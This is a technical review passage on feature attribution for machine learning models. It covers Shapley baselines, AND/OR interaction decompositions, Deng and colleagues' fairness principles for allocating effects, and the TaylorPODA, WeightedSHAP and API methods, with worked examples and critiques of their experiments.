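Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, propose letting the model decide. They consider a baseline correct if it produces the fewest large dividends. One of their examples is the function w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at (3, 4):

- With a baseline of (2, 3), the only effect is the pair's dividend of w, and each feature has a Shapley value of w/2.
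- With a baseline of (1, 1), the output at the baseline is 2w and the dividends are −4w, −3w and 6w. The Shapley values are −w and 0.

They prove that if k of the baseline values are wrong in this sense, a single product can produce up to 2ᵏ effects. Counting every effect is too slow for large inputs, so their method learns baselines by penalising the effects of small sets, where most of the surplus effects appear.

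On artificial functions, the method found the intended baseline values about 98% of the time. In a related test, all of its Shapley values were correct, compared with 83% for a baseline of zero and 73% for a baseline of the average. But the researchers had defined the correct answers by the same principle of fewest effects that the method uses. The tests therefore show that the method finds the baseline that fits this principle, not that this baseline represents absence.

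In one example from Ren, Zhou and colleagues, the function contains the term −1.98x₆(x₄ − 0.94), and both features are 1. The score for x₆ is −0.06 with the learned baseline and 0.87 with a baseline of zero. They call the second score wrong because the coefficient is negative. But when x₄ is 0, raising x₆ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1.86, so a positive score is correct for the zero baseline.

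The researchers also masked parts of 20 images from each of two datasets and measured how much interaction remained or newly appeared. On photographs, the learned baseline scored 0.12 (lower is better), conditional averages scored 0.40, and zero, average and blurred baselines scored 0.66 to 0.80. The learned baseline again had an advantage, because they had trained it to reduce such effects.

Taken literally for a single input, the principle allows a useless solution in which the baseline equals the input, so masking changes nothing and there are no effects. Ren, Zhou and colleagues add up the effects over many inputs, which prevents this if all the inputs share one baseline, but they also allow each input to have its own baseline.

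Even a shared baseline can be strange. The earlier spam filter, for example, is a logical OR of two phrases, so there are four possible kinds of message. Leaving out the empty set, a baseline with neither phrase produces five nonzero dividends across these messages: one for each message with a single phrase and three for the message with both. A baseline with both phrases produces only one, for the message with neither. Under the principle of fewest effects, the message with both spam phrases is therefore the "blank" one.

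The principle leads to this baseline because dividends are AND effects, and swapping the masked and unmasked states turns an OR into an AND. One could instead keep the natural baseline and use a different building block.

### OR terms

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, define an OR term for a set of features as an amount that counts if at least one of the features is present. The masked output of T is then the baseline output plus the OR terms of all sets that share a feature with T. Only one list of OR terms meets this requirement, and for a non-empty set S it is

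O(S) = −Σ over L⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) f(x_{N∖L})

where N∖L contains every feature except those in L. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) derives OR terms by exchanging masked and unmasked features in the formula for dividends. In effect, one starts with the full input and removes features, instead of starting with the baseline and adding them.

The spam filter has dividends of 1, 1 and −1, but only one nonzero OR term, which is 1 for the pair. A pure AND of two features has only one nonzero dividend, but its OR terms are 1, 1 and −1. For each function, either the dividends or the OR terms reproduce all four masked outputs exactly.

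The chain-of-thought prompt from earlier becomes much easier to read this way. Its three sentences had seven nonzero dividends, three of them negative. The same outputs need only three OR terms, all positive:

- 0.558 for any of the three sentences
- 0.429 for the first or second sentence
- 0.013 for the first or third sentence

These are 43, 33 and 1 of the 77 names. This would happen if any one sentence was enough for 43 names, either of the first two was enough for another 33, and either the first or the third was enough for the last one.

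Dividing each OR term equally among its features gives the same Shapley values as dividing each dividend equally. Suppose we add the features one at a time in a random order. An OR term for k features appears as soon as the first of them arrives, so that feature receives the whole term. Each of the k features is first in 1/k of the orders, so each receives 1/k of the term on average. The earlier result for dividends was the same, and the Shapley value is linear, so adding up a feature's shares of all the OR terms gives the same score as adding up its shares of all the dividends. For the first sentence of the prompt, the OR terms give 0.558/3 + 0.429/2 + 0.013/2 = 0.407, as before.

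With OR terms, leave-one-out and the standalone score swap roles. The standalone score includes in full every OR term that contains the feature, because adding the feature to the baseline triggers them all. Leave-one-out includes only the term for that feature alone, because when the feature is removed from the full input, the other features in a shared term still trigger it.

| Method | Share of a dividend, for k ≥ 2 | Share of an OR term, for k ≥ 2 |
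|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(k−1) | 1/2^(k−1) |
| Shapley value | 1/k | 1/k |

The pattern follows from the earlier rule, in which each other feature is present with probability t. For a given t, a feature's share of a dividend is t^(k−1). Its share of an OR term is (1 − t)^(k−1), because it changes that term only when its partners are all absent. Averaged over t, the two shares are equal if the distribution of t is symmetric about 1/2.

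The scores don't change with the building blocks, but some common descriptions of the methods do. For example, leave-one-out counts interactions several times if they are defined as AND effects, but ignores them if they are defined as OR effects.

Li and Zhang combine the two kinds of term. They split the masked outputs into a part for AND terms and a part for OR terms, choosing the split that minimizes the sum of the terms' absolute values. For some tasks, OR terms are enough. *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses them to explain image generators, where the network needs a component if it has to draw any of the patches that the component covers.

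### Do dividends describe what a network computes?

Both kinds of term reproduce the masked outputs of any model. Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has published a long series of papers defending versions of a further claim, that the large terms are patterns the network has learned and uses. The group has also published several objections to this claim.

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) give the most recent defence in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They extracted AND and OR terms from image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a classifier of 3D objects, using nine or ten features per input. The average number of large terms per input ranged from 10 to 79, depending on the model. The 100 largest terms explained about 99.7% of the variation in the masked outputs.

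This is substantial compression, since ten features have 1,024 masked outputs. But a model with mostly pairwise interactions would need few terms anyway, because ten features give only 55 single features and pairs. The compression is also less surprising because the extraction method searches for small terms and tolerates small errors in the outputs.

The group has tried to prove that such sparsity is to be expected. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, assume three things about the network:

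- Its high-order derivatives are zero.
- Its confidence rises as one masks less of the input.
- Its confidence doesn't fall too sharply when one masks more.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) takes as its first condition that no interaction involves more than M features. This assumes a good part of the conclusion. With ten features and M = 3, for example, it would rule out 848 of the 1,024 possible sets of features.

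Zhang and colleagues replace these conditions with two that concern only the average output when k features are present. This average must rise with k, and it must do so smoothly. But large effects can cancel in these averages, as when one pair has a dividend of 5 and another has −5. The bound on the number of terms therefore includes a factor for cancellation, which the researchers measured instead of deriving. It averaged 0.38 for language models and 0.25 for image classifiers, where 1 would mean no cancellation. Measuring this factor requires extracting the terms first, so the two conditions alone don't guarantee few terms.

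Large terms also tend to recur across inputs and networks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a list of 100 terms covered 83% of the large terms in pictures of faces with glasses and 69% of those in 3D motorbikes. A random list of that size would cover about 10%. In earlier tests of whether networks encode concepts, Li and Zhang found that 50% to 95% of one network's large dividends were also large in a second network trained for the same task, compared with less than 5% for randomly chosen sets. When they trained networks on data with wrong labels, fewer of the large dividends recurred from one input to another.

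These results show that the large terms reflect something the networks learned from the data, but not that the networks work with ANDs and ORs. Two networks that respond similarly to masking will have similar dividends, similar OR terms, and similar coefficients in any other decomposition that isn't too sensitive to small differences.

Another problem with the mixed decomposition, as Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) themselves note in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, is that the search for the smallest terms can give different results depending on where it starts. They ran it twice on the same language model and sentence, from two different starting points, and only 21% of the 100 largest terms were the same. Shapley values can't be used to choose the better list, because equal division gives the same scores for any split that reproduces the outputs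 exactly.

Chen, Lou and colleagues respond by extracting terms from several networks at once, with a lower penalty for terms the networks share. This increases the overlap between networks, but because the procedure rewards overlap, the increase is weak evidence that the shared terms are the real ones.

Networks that work differently inside can also have identical dividends. For example, no list of dividends can distinguish the earlier network with two ReLU units from the single unit that computes the same function.

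Zhang and colleagues now describe their terms more cautiously, as a projection of the network's behaviour that is "not fully equivalent to the true function". They also hold that the whole network encodes an interaction, rather than particular neurons. If so, one can't test the claim by finding and switching off the neurons responsible for an interaction. The evidence then has to come from the network's outputs on masked inputs, which AND terms, OR terms and many mixtures of the two fit equally well.

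## Three tests of a fair allocation and the evidence for them

Once we have chosen a baseline and a way of splitting the prediction into effects, we can ask whether a method divides those effects fairly. Deng and colleagues propose three principles for judging this:

- Low approximation error: the terms a method uses should account for almost all of the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.
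- No credit to uninvolved features: a feature's share of an effect should be zero if the feature isn't part of that effect.
- Complete allocation: the shares of each effect should sum to one.

In the study-room example, the book must get all of its own 3, and the remaining 2 must go to the book, desk and lamp in amounts that add up to 2. Here are the verdicts on the fourteen methods:

| Method | Low approximation error | No credit to uninvolved features | Complete allocation | Reason for failure |
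|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Expected Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Deep SHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Leave-one-out | Yes | Yes | No | Gives each member the whole interaction effect |
| Prediction Difference | Yes | Yes | No | Does the same at every baseline |
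| Occlusion-patch | Yes | No | No | Gives each pixel the effect of its whole patch |
| LRP-αβ | Yes | No | Yes | Moves effects between positive and negative inputs |
| Deep Taylor | Yes | No | Yes | Gives positive inputs the effects of negative ones |
| Gradient×Input | No | Yes | Yes | Uses only terms of total degree one |
| LRP-ε | No | Yes | Yes | Equals Gradient×Input in ReLU networks |
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes | Treats the upper layers as linear |

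The principles overlap. If the shares of every effect sum to one, the scores add up to the full difference in output, so complete allocation already implies a low approximation error. Gradient×Input can pass one and fail the other only because Deng and colleagues check complete allocation just for the terms that a method uses. Its scores in the running example add up to 26 instead of 12. (In the expansion around the baseline, it uses every term but counts some several times, so the two verdicts would swap.)

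### Six methods pass and still disagree

The three principles don't rank the six methods that pass all of them, although Deng and colleagues write in the abstract of the journal version that the principles allow a "direct and fair comparison" of methods. In the running example, the Shapley value gives (7, 5) and Integrated Gradients gives (8, 4), and both pass.

The principles also allow much stranger scores. They fix the independent effects, 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, but leave the division of the remaining 6 open. Any two scores that add up to 12 pass, including (22, −10), which divides the 6 into 18 for x₁ and −12 for x₂. The Harsanyi set excludes this division because it doesn't allow negative shares, but it still contains every division from (4, 8) to (10, 2).

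For Rescale, RevealCancel and Deep SHAP, three of the six methods, the result holds only for a single layer. The two networks from earlier both compute an AND of x₁, x₂ and x₃, one with two ReLU units and the other with one. A larger network can subtract the second from the first and add x₄. When the features lie between 0 and 1, this network always outputs x₄, so the other three features have no effect. But all three methods give x₁, x₂ and x₃ scores of (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) in the first network and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the second. Their scores in the combined network are the differences, −1/12, −1/12 and 1/6, so features with no effect get nonzero scores. Only the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients pass for whole networks.

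### How the verdicts have changed

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), the group's first paper on the framework, used a different list of principles. It combined two of the current principles into one, correct assignment, and included another that required an unbiased baseline. The paper applied this list to thirteen of the fourteen methods above, plus a version of DeepLIFT that averages over baselines. Several of the verdicts differed from the current ones.

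Leave-one-out now fails because it counts interactions several times, when previously it failed because it ignored them. The method is the same, but the researchers moved the expansion from the input, where leave-one-out includes only single-feature terms, to the baseline.

Grad-CAM passed every test in that version because the layers above the last convolutional layer are often simple enough for a linear function to approximate. It now fails because it uses a linear function. Either result can be right, depending on the network, because the linear function is exact for only some of them.

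Integrated Gradients failed the baseline principle. Deng and colleagues call a baseline unbiased if it differs from the input by a similar amount for every feature. A black baseline is biased because it differs from a white pixel by 255 and from a black pixel by 0. The black pixel then scores zero even if it belongs to the object in the picture. The Shapley value passed this principle, but that is hard to justify because it also gives a black pixel zero when the baseline is black.

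The three tests don't cover the choice of baseline, which is a large gap. If the baseline equals the input, every effect and every score is zero, but the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients still pass the tests.

### Comparing predicted and actual scores

The experiments test whether the formulas for the shares are correct and, separately, whether methods that satisfy more principles do better on other measures.

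Deng and colleagues tested the formulas in the comparison described earlier, using models of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For each of seven methods, they measured the error as the size of the difference between the predicted and actual scores, divided by the size of the actual scores.

One model was quadratic, with no terms above total degree two. The error was 0.12% for Integrated Gradients, 0.16% for Expected Gradients and zero for the other five. The two small errors come from approximating the integral. The other model was a three-layer network with logistic units. Apart from Gradient×Input, whose error is zero by definition, the errors were:

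- 0.82% for Integrated Gradients and 0.90% for Expected Gradients
- 1.18% for the Shapley value
- 2.36% for Occlusion-patch with patches of 2 by 2 pixels, 2.46% for leave-one-out and 2.69% for Prediction Difference

These errors are small, but they only cover short distances, because each baseline was a noisy copy of the input.

The test also cut off the expansion at total degree two, so the only interaction terms left are plain products of two features. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both split these in half, so their predicted scores from the same baseline are identical. The proofs support the two methods' rules, but this experiment can't distinguish between them.

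An earlier version of the test gave less flattering results. In their first paper, Deng and colleagues also tried a three-layer convolutional network with logistic units, using an expansion around the input. The error was 13% for leave-one-out, 33% for DeepLIFT Rescale and 40% for Integrated Gradients. (The printed formula squares the sizes before dividing. If they calculated it that way, the unsquared error for Integrated Gradients would be about 63%.)

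They blame the cut-off at degree two rather than the formulas, and the evidence supports them. On average, the terms up to degree two missed the true change in output by 42% for this network, compared with 8% for the simpler one. For Integrated Gradients, images with larger approximation errors also tended to have larger score errors (correlation 0.72). But terms of degree three and above therefore mattered a lot even in a small convolutional network, and those are the terms that Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can divide differently. The 2023 comparison of predicted and actual scores doesn't include a convolutional network.

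### Infidelity

The second kind of experiment uses an existing measure, infidelity. The experimenter changes part of the input, predicts the change in output by adding up the scores of the changed features, and squares the error. Infidelity is the average squared error over many such changes, so lower is better.

For the running example, suppose we remove x₁, x₂ or both, with equal probability. The output really falls by 10, 8 and 12.

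| Method | Scores | Predicted fall without x₁ | Without x₂ | Without both | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (7, 5) | 7 | 5 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | (8, 4) | 8 | 4 | 12 | 6.7 |
| Leave-one-out | (10, 8) | 10 | 8 | 18 | 12.0 |
| Gradient×Input | (16, 10) | 16 | 10 | 26 | 78.7 |
| Lowest possible | (8, 6) | 8 | 6 | 14 | 4.0 |

The two methods that pass all three principles do better here than the two that don't. But the best possible scores, (8, 6), add up to 14 and so fail complete allocation. The methods' ranking also depends on which features we remove. If we only removed one feature at a time, leave-one-out would have an infidelity of zero, compared with 9 for the Shapley value and 10 for Integrated Gradients.

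Deng and colleagues tested attribution methods on two small networks with logistic units, one of them convolutional, by removing square regions from MNIST digits. They plotted infidelity against the number of principles each method satisfies, and found that methods satisfying all three usually had lower infidelity. This result is partly built into the test. When an interaction lies entirely inside a removed square, scores that divide all of it among its pixels predict its loss exactly, while leave-one-out counts it once for every pixel involved. Deng and colleagues concede that a method can do well on infidelity without satisfying the principles.

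In their first paper, Deng and colleagues tested more directly whether extra terms help. They compared explanations that used only terms of total degree one with explanations that also used terms of degree two. The extra terms lowered the average infidelity from 0.48 to 0.27 on a convolutional network with logistic units, and from 0.84 to 0.75 on one with softplus units. This supports the principle of low approximation error, but it doesn't show how to divide the terms.

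### Bounding boxes

The last experiment used photographs from ImageNet in which people had drawn a box around the main object. For a box containing m pixels, Deng and colleagues took the m pixels with the highest scores and measured what fraction of them fell inside the box. They kept only images whose box covered less than 33% of the picture, so a random ranking would score below 33% on average. They used VGG-16 and VGG-19, convolutional networks with 16 and 19 layers.

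Methods that satisfied all three principles did "a bit better on average". Deng and colleagues concede that the test measures agreement with human intuition about where the object is, which may differ from what the network uses. For example, if a network recognises a boat partly by the water around it, an accurate explanation would score lower for highlighting the water.

The test is also a poor match for the principles. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would violate complete allocation without changing the result. Giving credit to uninvolved pixels could improve the result, because a box contains many pixels that the network may not need. VGG networks also normally use ReLU, for which the Taylor expansion doesn't hold.

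The first paper reported similar trends on both measures, and included a third large network, ResNet-18, in the bounding-box test. But it used a different list of principles, under which DeepLIFT Rescale satisfied one rather than three and Gradient×Input satisfied none rather than two. Since both lists are consistent with the results, the results are weak evidence for either. They suggest that methods such as Integrated Gradients do better than Gradient×Input on these measures, but they don't show which principle is responsible.

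### When scores should add up

Complete allocation is a sensible requirement for scores that are meant to be parts of a total. If a bank splits an applicant's predicted risk into amounts for income, debt and age, those amounts should add up to the difference between the predicted risk and the baseline.

Leave-one-out measures how much the output would change if we removed one feature and kept the others. In the running example, removing x₁ lowers the output by 10, so its leave-one-out score is 10. The Shapley value of 7 doesn't measure this change, because it averages the 10 with the 4 that x₁ adds by itself. The leave-one-out scores add up to 18, which is a problem only if we treat them as parts of the output. Failing the test is therefore a reason to avoid adding up the scores, not a reason to reject leave-one-out.

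Giving credit to uninvolved features is harder to defend. A pixel's score under Occlusion-patch can come entirely from its neighbours, so it measures the patch's effect rather than the pixel's.

Deng and colleagues themselves say that satisfying the principles doesn't make a method's scores "ideal attributions", and that the right method depends on the task.

In the longer 2021 version, Deng and colleagues argue more fully that the Shapley value may suit images better than Integrated Gradients, because neighbouring pixels usually matter about equally, which favours an equal split. But they say the Shapley value requires too much computation for images, because the number of masked outputs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For inputs with many features, they recommend methods that average over baselines, such as Expected Gradients.

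For Integrated Gradients, they give the example of three investors who put in 10, 2 and 1 and earn a joint return of

x₁x₂² + x₁³x₂ + x₁²x₂x₃² = 2,240

Integrated Gradients gives the three investors about 1,593, 567 and 80, while the Shapley value gives the first two 1,087 each and the third 67. Deng and colleagues prefer Integrated Gradients in this case because whoever invests more deserves a higher return.

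But Integrated Gradients divides each term according to its exponents, not the amounts invested. If the return were x₁³x₂ and the first investor put in 2 while the second put in 10, Integrated Gradients would give the first investor 60 of the 80. The argument does work when the return depends only on the total invested, because Integrated Gradients satisfies the proportionality condition.

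## Allocation rules designed from the decomposition

Any division of an interaction effect among its members passes the three tests as long as the shares add up to one. In most methods, the shares are a by-product of another calculation, such as averaging over orders or following a gradient, but a few methods are designed around a particular choice of shares. The running example has only one share to choose. If x₁ gets a share s of the interaction effect of 6, the scores are 4 + 6s for x₁ and 8 − 6s for x₂.

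### TaylorPODA leaves the shares open

Tang and colleagues base their method, TaylorPODA, on three postulates that closely resemble the principles of Deng and colleagues:

- **Precision:** each independent effect goes entirely to its own feature.
- **Federation:** an interaction effect goes only to features in its set.
- **Zero-discrepancy:** the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output.

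The formula starts from the leave-one-out score, which includes the whole of every interaction effect that involves the feature, and subtracts the part that should go to the other members:

aᵢ = (leave-one-out score of i) − Σ (1 − s(i, S)) × H(S)

The sum covers every set S of two or more features that contains i, and s(i, S) is the feature's share of that set's dividend. This leaves the feature's independent effect plus its share of each interaction effect. The only restrictions are that the shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to one within each set, so the scores always belong to the Harsanyi set. With eight features, there are 247 sets of two or more, and 769 shares can be chosen freely.

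Despite its name, the method needs only masked outputs, not a Taylor expansion. In the experiments, Tang and colleagues estimate these outputs with a second model that predicts conditional averages. When features are correlated, the resulting dividends don't match groups of Taylor terms, as in the earlier example of the model 4x₁.

### Searching for the shares

To choose the shares, TaylorPODA uses a measure from Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*: the area under the prediction recovery error curve, or AUP. One calculates it as follows:

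1. Rank the features by the absolute size of their scores.
2. Start with every feature masked and restore them one at a time in that order.
3. After each step, record how far the masked output is from the prediction.
4. Add up these distances.

A low AUP means that the top-ranked features recover most of the prediction by themselves. In the running example, restoring x₁ first leaves an error of 12 − 4 = 8, and restoring x₂ first leaves an error of 10. Restoring the other feature then brings the error to 0 in both cases, so the AUP is 8 if x₁ ranks first and 10 if x₂ does.

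TaylorPODA draws 16 random sets of shares for each prediction and keeps the one with the lowest AUP. In the running example, x₁ ranks first whenever its share is above 1/3. All such shares give the same AUP, so the search can't distinguish (7, 5), (8, 4) and (9.9, 2.1).

Kwon and Zou's own method, WeightedSHAP, has much less freedom. It averages a feature's marginal effects with one weight for each number of features already present, so all members of a set get the same share of its dividend. Its candidates include the standalone score, the Shapley value and leave-one-out, so its AUP can never be higher than the Shapley value's when both use the same masked outputs. TaylorPODA doesn't guarantee this, because its 16 random draws may not include the equal split.

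(Tang and colleagues mark WeightedSHAP as failing precision, but Kwon and Zou require its weights to add up to one, so it passes. It does fail zero-discrepancy.)

### How TaylorPODA performed

Tang and colleagues trained small neural networks with smooth activations on six tabular datasets. Three of the tasks were classification (breast cancer, rice varieties and survival on the Titanic), and three were regression (the age of abalone, Californian house prices and the strength of concrete). This table gives the average AUP over 100 held-out predictions per dataset:

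| Dataset | Leave-one-out | LIME | Shapley value | WeightedSHAP | TaylorPODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.672 | 0.790 | 0.874 | 0.519 | 0.601 |
| Rice | 0.595 | 0.694 | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.493 |
| Titanic | 0.530 | 0.625 | 0.516 | 0.392 | 0.444 |
| Abalone | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.161 | 0.104 | 0.092 |
| California | 0.171 | 0.263 | 0.186 | 0.133 | 0.154 |
| Concrete | 0.373 | 0.343 | 0.274 | 0.226 | 0.221 |

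TaylorPODA did better than the Shapley value on all six datasets, but better than WeightedSHAP on only two, where the confidence intervals overlap. In 12 further comparisons using ReLU networks and XGBoost, it beat the Shapley value every time and WeightedSHAP twice, and lost to leave-one-out three times. TaylorPODA usually loses to WeightedSHAP, which is simpler and less flexible, possibly because 16 random draws are very few for choosing hundreds of free shares.

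The researchers also report two measures that neither method optimises directly. Both restore the features in the same order but track the predictions' accuracy or squared error. TaylorPODA was best or tied for best on four of the six datasets in the main test. This is somewhat reassuring, but these measures also depend only on the ranking.

A 784-pixel image has far too many subsets to evaluate, so Tang and colleagues subtract only the dividends of sets up to a certain size, which was two in an earlier version of the paper. Every member of a larger set then keeps that set's whole effect, as in leave-one-out. In the study-room example, a limit of two would give the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, for a total of 9 instead of 5. The shortcut therefore violates zero-discrepancy, the postulate that distinguishes TaylorPODA from WeightedSHAP.

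### Does a better AUP make a better explanation?

Tang and colleagues are right that a fixed rule such as the equal split is arbitrary, because the dividends don't determine the shares. They also argue that without a known correct explanation, it makes sense to fit the shares to the user's goal. This works for a user who wants a short list of features that nearly reproduces the prediction, because AUP measures how well a ranking does this.

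But this user doesn't need attribution scores. With eight features, TaylorPODA already calculates all 256 masked outputs. A computer could use these outputs to check all 40,320 possible rankings and find the lowest AUP exactly.

Dividing the output among features gives each score a size as well as a rank, but AUP constrains the sizes very little. For a pure AND of two features with an output of 1, both rankings have an AUP of 1, so the search may return (0.9, 0.1) on one run and (0.2, 0.8) on the next, although the features are interchangeable. Comparisons between predictions also become unreliable. If income scores 3 for one loan applicant and 5 for another, the difference may come from the shares rather than from the model's behavior.

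Which ranking is better can depend on the measure. In an earlier example, feature A had an independent effect of 5, and feature B had an independent effect of 3 and an interaction effect of 3 with C. If C has no effect by itself, the prediction is 11 above the baseline. The Shapley ranking (A, B, C) has an AUP of 6 + 3 + 0 = 9, which is better than the 8 + 3 + 0 = 11 of the leave-one-out ranking (B, A, C). But leave-one-out does better if we test the rankings by removing features from the full input, because removing B lowers the output by 6 and removing A lowers it by only 5.

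Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is "no agreed-upon metric" for attribution methods and let users supply their own. Users who tune the shares therefore choose a metric instead of choosing the shares directly. This can be an improvement if they have a definite task, but a low AUP is not evidence that the shares are correct.

### Pairwise interactions in context

TaylorPODA keeps the requirement that scores add up. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that this requirement is itself the problem when features are redundant. They begin by rewriting the Shapley value in terms of how one feature changes the marginal effect of another. For features i and j, and a set T of other features that are already present, this interaction is

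I(i, j | T) = f(x_{T∪{i,j}}) − f(x_{T∪{i}}) − f(x_{T∪{j}}) + f(x_T)

If we write each masked output as a sum of dividends, every dividend whose set lacks i or j cancels out of the interaction between i and j. This leaves the sum of the dividends of all sets made up of i, j and any subset of T. If T is empty, the interaction is the pair's dividend.

Now suppose the features arrive one at a time. Before anything has arrived, the marginal effect of i is its standalone score. Each time another feature j arrives ahead of i, this marginal effect changes by I(i, j | T), where T contains the features that arrived before j. Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley value:

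aᵢ = (standalone score of i) + Σ over j and T of t!(n − t − 1)!/n! × I(i, j | T)

Here t is the number of features in T, and the fraction is the proportion of orders that start with the features in T, followed immediately by j. In the study-room example, the book's standalone score is 3. Its interaction with the desk is 0 in an empty scene and 2 once the lamp is there, and its interaction with the lamp is 0 in an empty scene and 2 once the desk is there. Each interaction of 2 has a weight of 1/6, so the book's Shapley value is 3 + 2/6 + 2/6 = 3.67, as before.

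### Dropping the negative interactions

The new rule, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), uses the same formula but replaces every negative interaction with zero. API equals the Shapley value if a model has no negative interactions in any context, and the standalone score if it has no positive ones.

Removing negative dividends instead would give different results. In the earlier OR of three features, the full set's dividend of +1 only corrects for the pairs' dividends of −1. Removing the pairs' dividends but keeping the full set's would give each feature 1 + 1/3. API gives each feature 1, because the interaction of two features is −1 when the third is absent and −1 + 1 = 0 when it is present.

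Chang and colleagues illustrate the rule with eight features that are each 0 or 1:

f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

With all features present, the output is 4 + 7 = 11. Feature 8 adds 7 if it arrives before the other three features in its group, which happens in a quarter of the orders, and 1 otherwise. Its Shapley value is 7/4 + 3/4 = 2.5. Feature 4 adds 4 if it arrives first in its group and 3 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 3.25.

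| Feature | Standalone | Shapley value | Leave-one-out | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.25 | 3 | 4 |
| 5, 6 and 7 (each) | 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 2.5 | 1 | 7 |
| Sum | 32 | 11 | 4 | 32 |

Chang and colleagues find it counterintuitive that feature 4 outranks feature 8. But feature 8 has three close substitutes worth 6 each, and feature 4 has none worth more than 1, so deleting feature 8 would lower the prediction by 1 and deleting feature 4 would lower it by 3. The Shapley ranking is reasonable for measuring how much the prediction depends on a feature, while API's ranking is better for measuring what a feature could contribute when its substitutes are missing.

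API also gives exactly the standalone scores here, since no interaction in this model is positive. The same is true of the paper's second example, a sum of two saturating logistic functions. These examples show why someone might prefer standalone scores to Shapley values, but not what API adds to standalone scores. That advantage appears only in models with both positive and negative interactions, where API can credit a feature for the positive ones without penalising it for redundancy.

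### What API gives up

The scores no longer add up to the prediction, which is the most obvious drawback. In the example, they total 32 for an output of 11. API removes only negative amounts, so no feature scores below its Shapley value, and the total can be too high but not too low.

Chang and colleagues defend this with an argument from game theory. They argue that dividing the full output makes sense when players form the complete group because it benefits all of them, and that negative interactions undermine that reason. This argument is weak when applied to a model, since input features don't decide whether to cooperate. If the scores are meant to be parts of a total, they should add up to it whatever the signs of the interactions.

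API also discards negative interactions that don't come from redundancy or saturation. In the earlier example of "not good", whose output is −1, API drops the pair's dividend of −3 and gives "good" a score of 2 and "not" a score of 0. The prediction is negative, but the only nonzero score in its explanation is positive. Chang and colleagues warn that removing every negative interaction can misrepresent some features when a fall in the output is meaningful, and they suggest gentler functions for such cases. One of these, softplus, turns an interaction of zero into a positive number, so a feature that the model ignores still gets a positive score.

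Another problem is that API's scores depend on which class we explain. For the spam filter that responds to either of two phrases, API gives each phrase 1 towards "spam". The output for "not spam" is one minus the output for "spam", so each phrase has a standalone score of −1 and the pair's interaction is +1. API keeps this interaction and gives each phrase −1 + 1/2 = −0.5. Each phrase's Shapley values for the two classes are 0.5 and −0.5, equal and opposite, as one would expect of two descriptions of the same decision. API's scores aren't equal and opposite because API isn't linear, so no fixed table of shares can describe it.

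### API on image and text models

Chang and colleagues tested API on a BERT model that classifies film reviews and on two image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, with each image divided into 400 patches. To save time, they estimated each interaction from gradients. They took the slope of the output with respect to feature i at its baseline value, measured how much adding feature j changed that slope, and multiplied the change by the difference between feature i's actual and baseline values.

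This shortcut keeps only the Taylor terms in which feature i has degree one. In the running example, the slope of 6x₁²x₂ with respect to x₁ is zero at x₁ = 0 whether or not x₂ is present, so x₁ gets nothing from the interaction. The term has degree one in x₂, so x₂ still gets its full share, 3. The estimated scores are (4, 5), while the exact API scores are (7, 5).

One experiment restored patches in order of their scores until the classifier's output probabilities almost matched those for the full image:

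| Method | Average number of patches needed, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| API | 203 |
| KernelSHAP (a sampling estimate of the Shapley value) | 272 |
| Shapley value, estimated from sampled interactions | 282 |
| Integrated Gradients | 343 |

The third row uses the same interactions as API but keeps the negative ones, so dropping them reduced the number of patches by 28%. This is good evidence that API produces more compact explanations. However, the experiment again tests how quickly a ranking recovers the prediction, which favours methods that don't penalise redundancy. A second test measured the output after adding the top 30% of patches or removing the bottom 30%. API usually did better, but KernelSHAP sometimes beat it, which Chang and colleagues suspect is due to the gradient shortcut.

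The other evidence is visual. On a picture of a red panda, API concentrated on the eyes, nose and front paws, while the Shapley estimate was more spread out. In a negative film review, the Shapley estimate highlighted "hardly be" and API highlighted the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". API's version is easier to read, but this doesn't show that the model relies on the whole phrase. API is also slow. Using 30 sampled orders, which was enough for stable results, took about three minutes per image on a graphics card.

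### Unequal shares from outside knowledge

The weighted Shapley value assigns each feature a positive weight in advance and divides each set's dividend among its members in proportion to those weights. If x₁ has twice the weight of x₂, the scores in the running example are (8, 4). Integrated Gradients produces the same scores, but its shares depend on the powers in each term, whereas the Shapley weights stay the same for every interaction.

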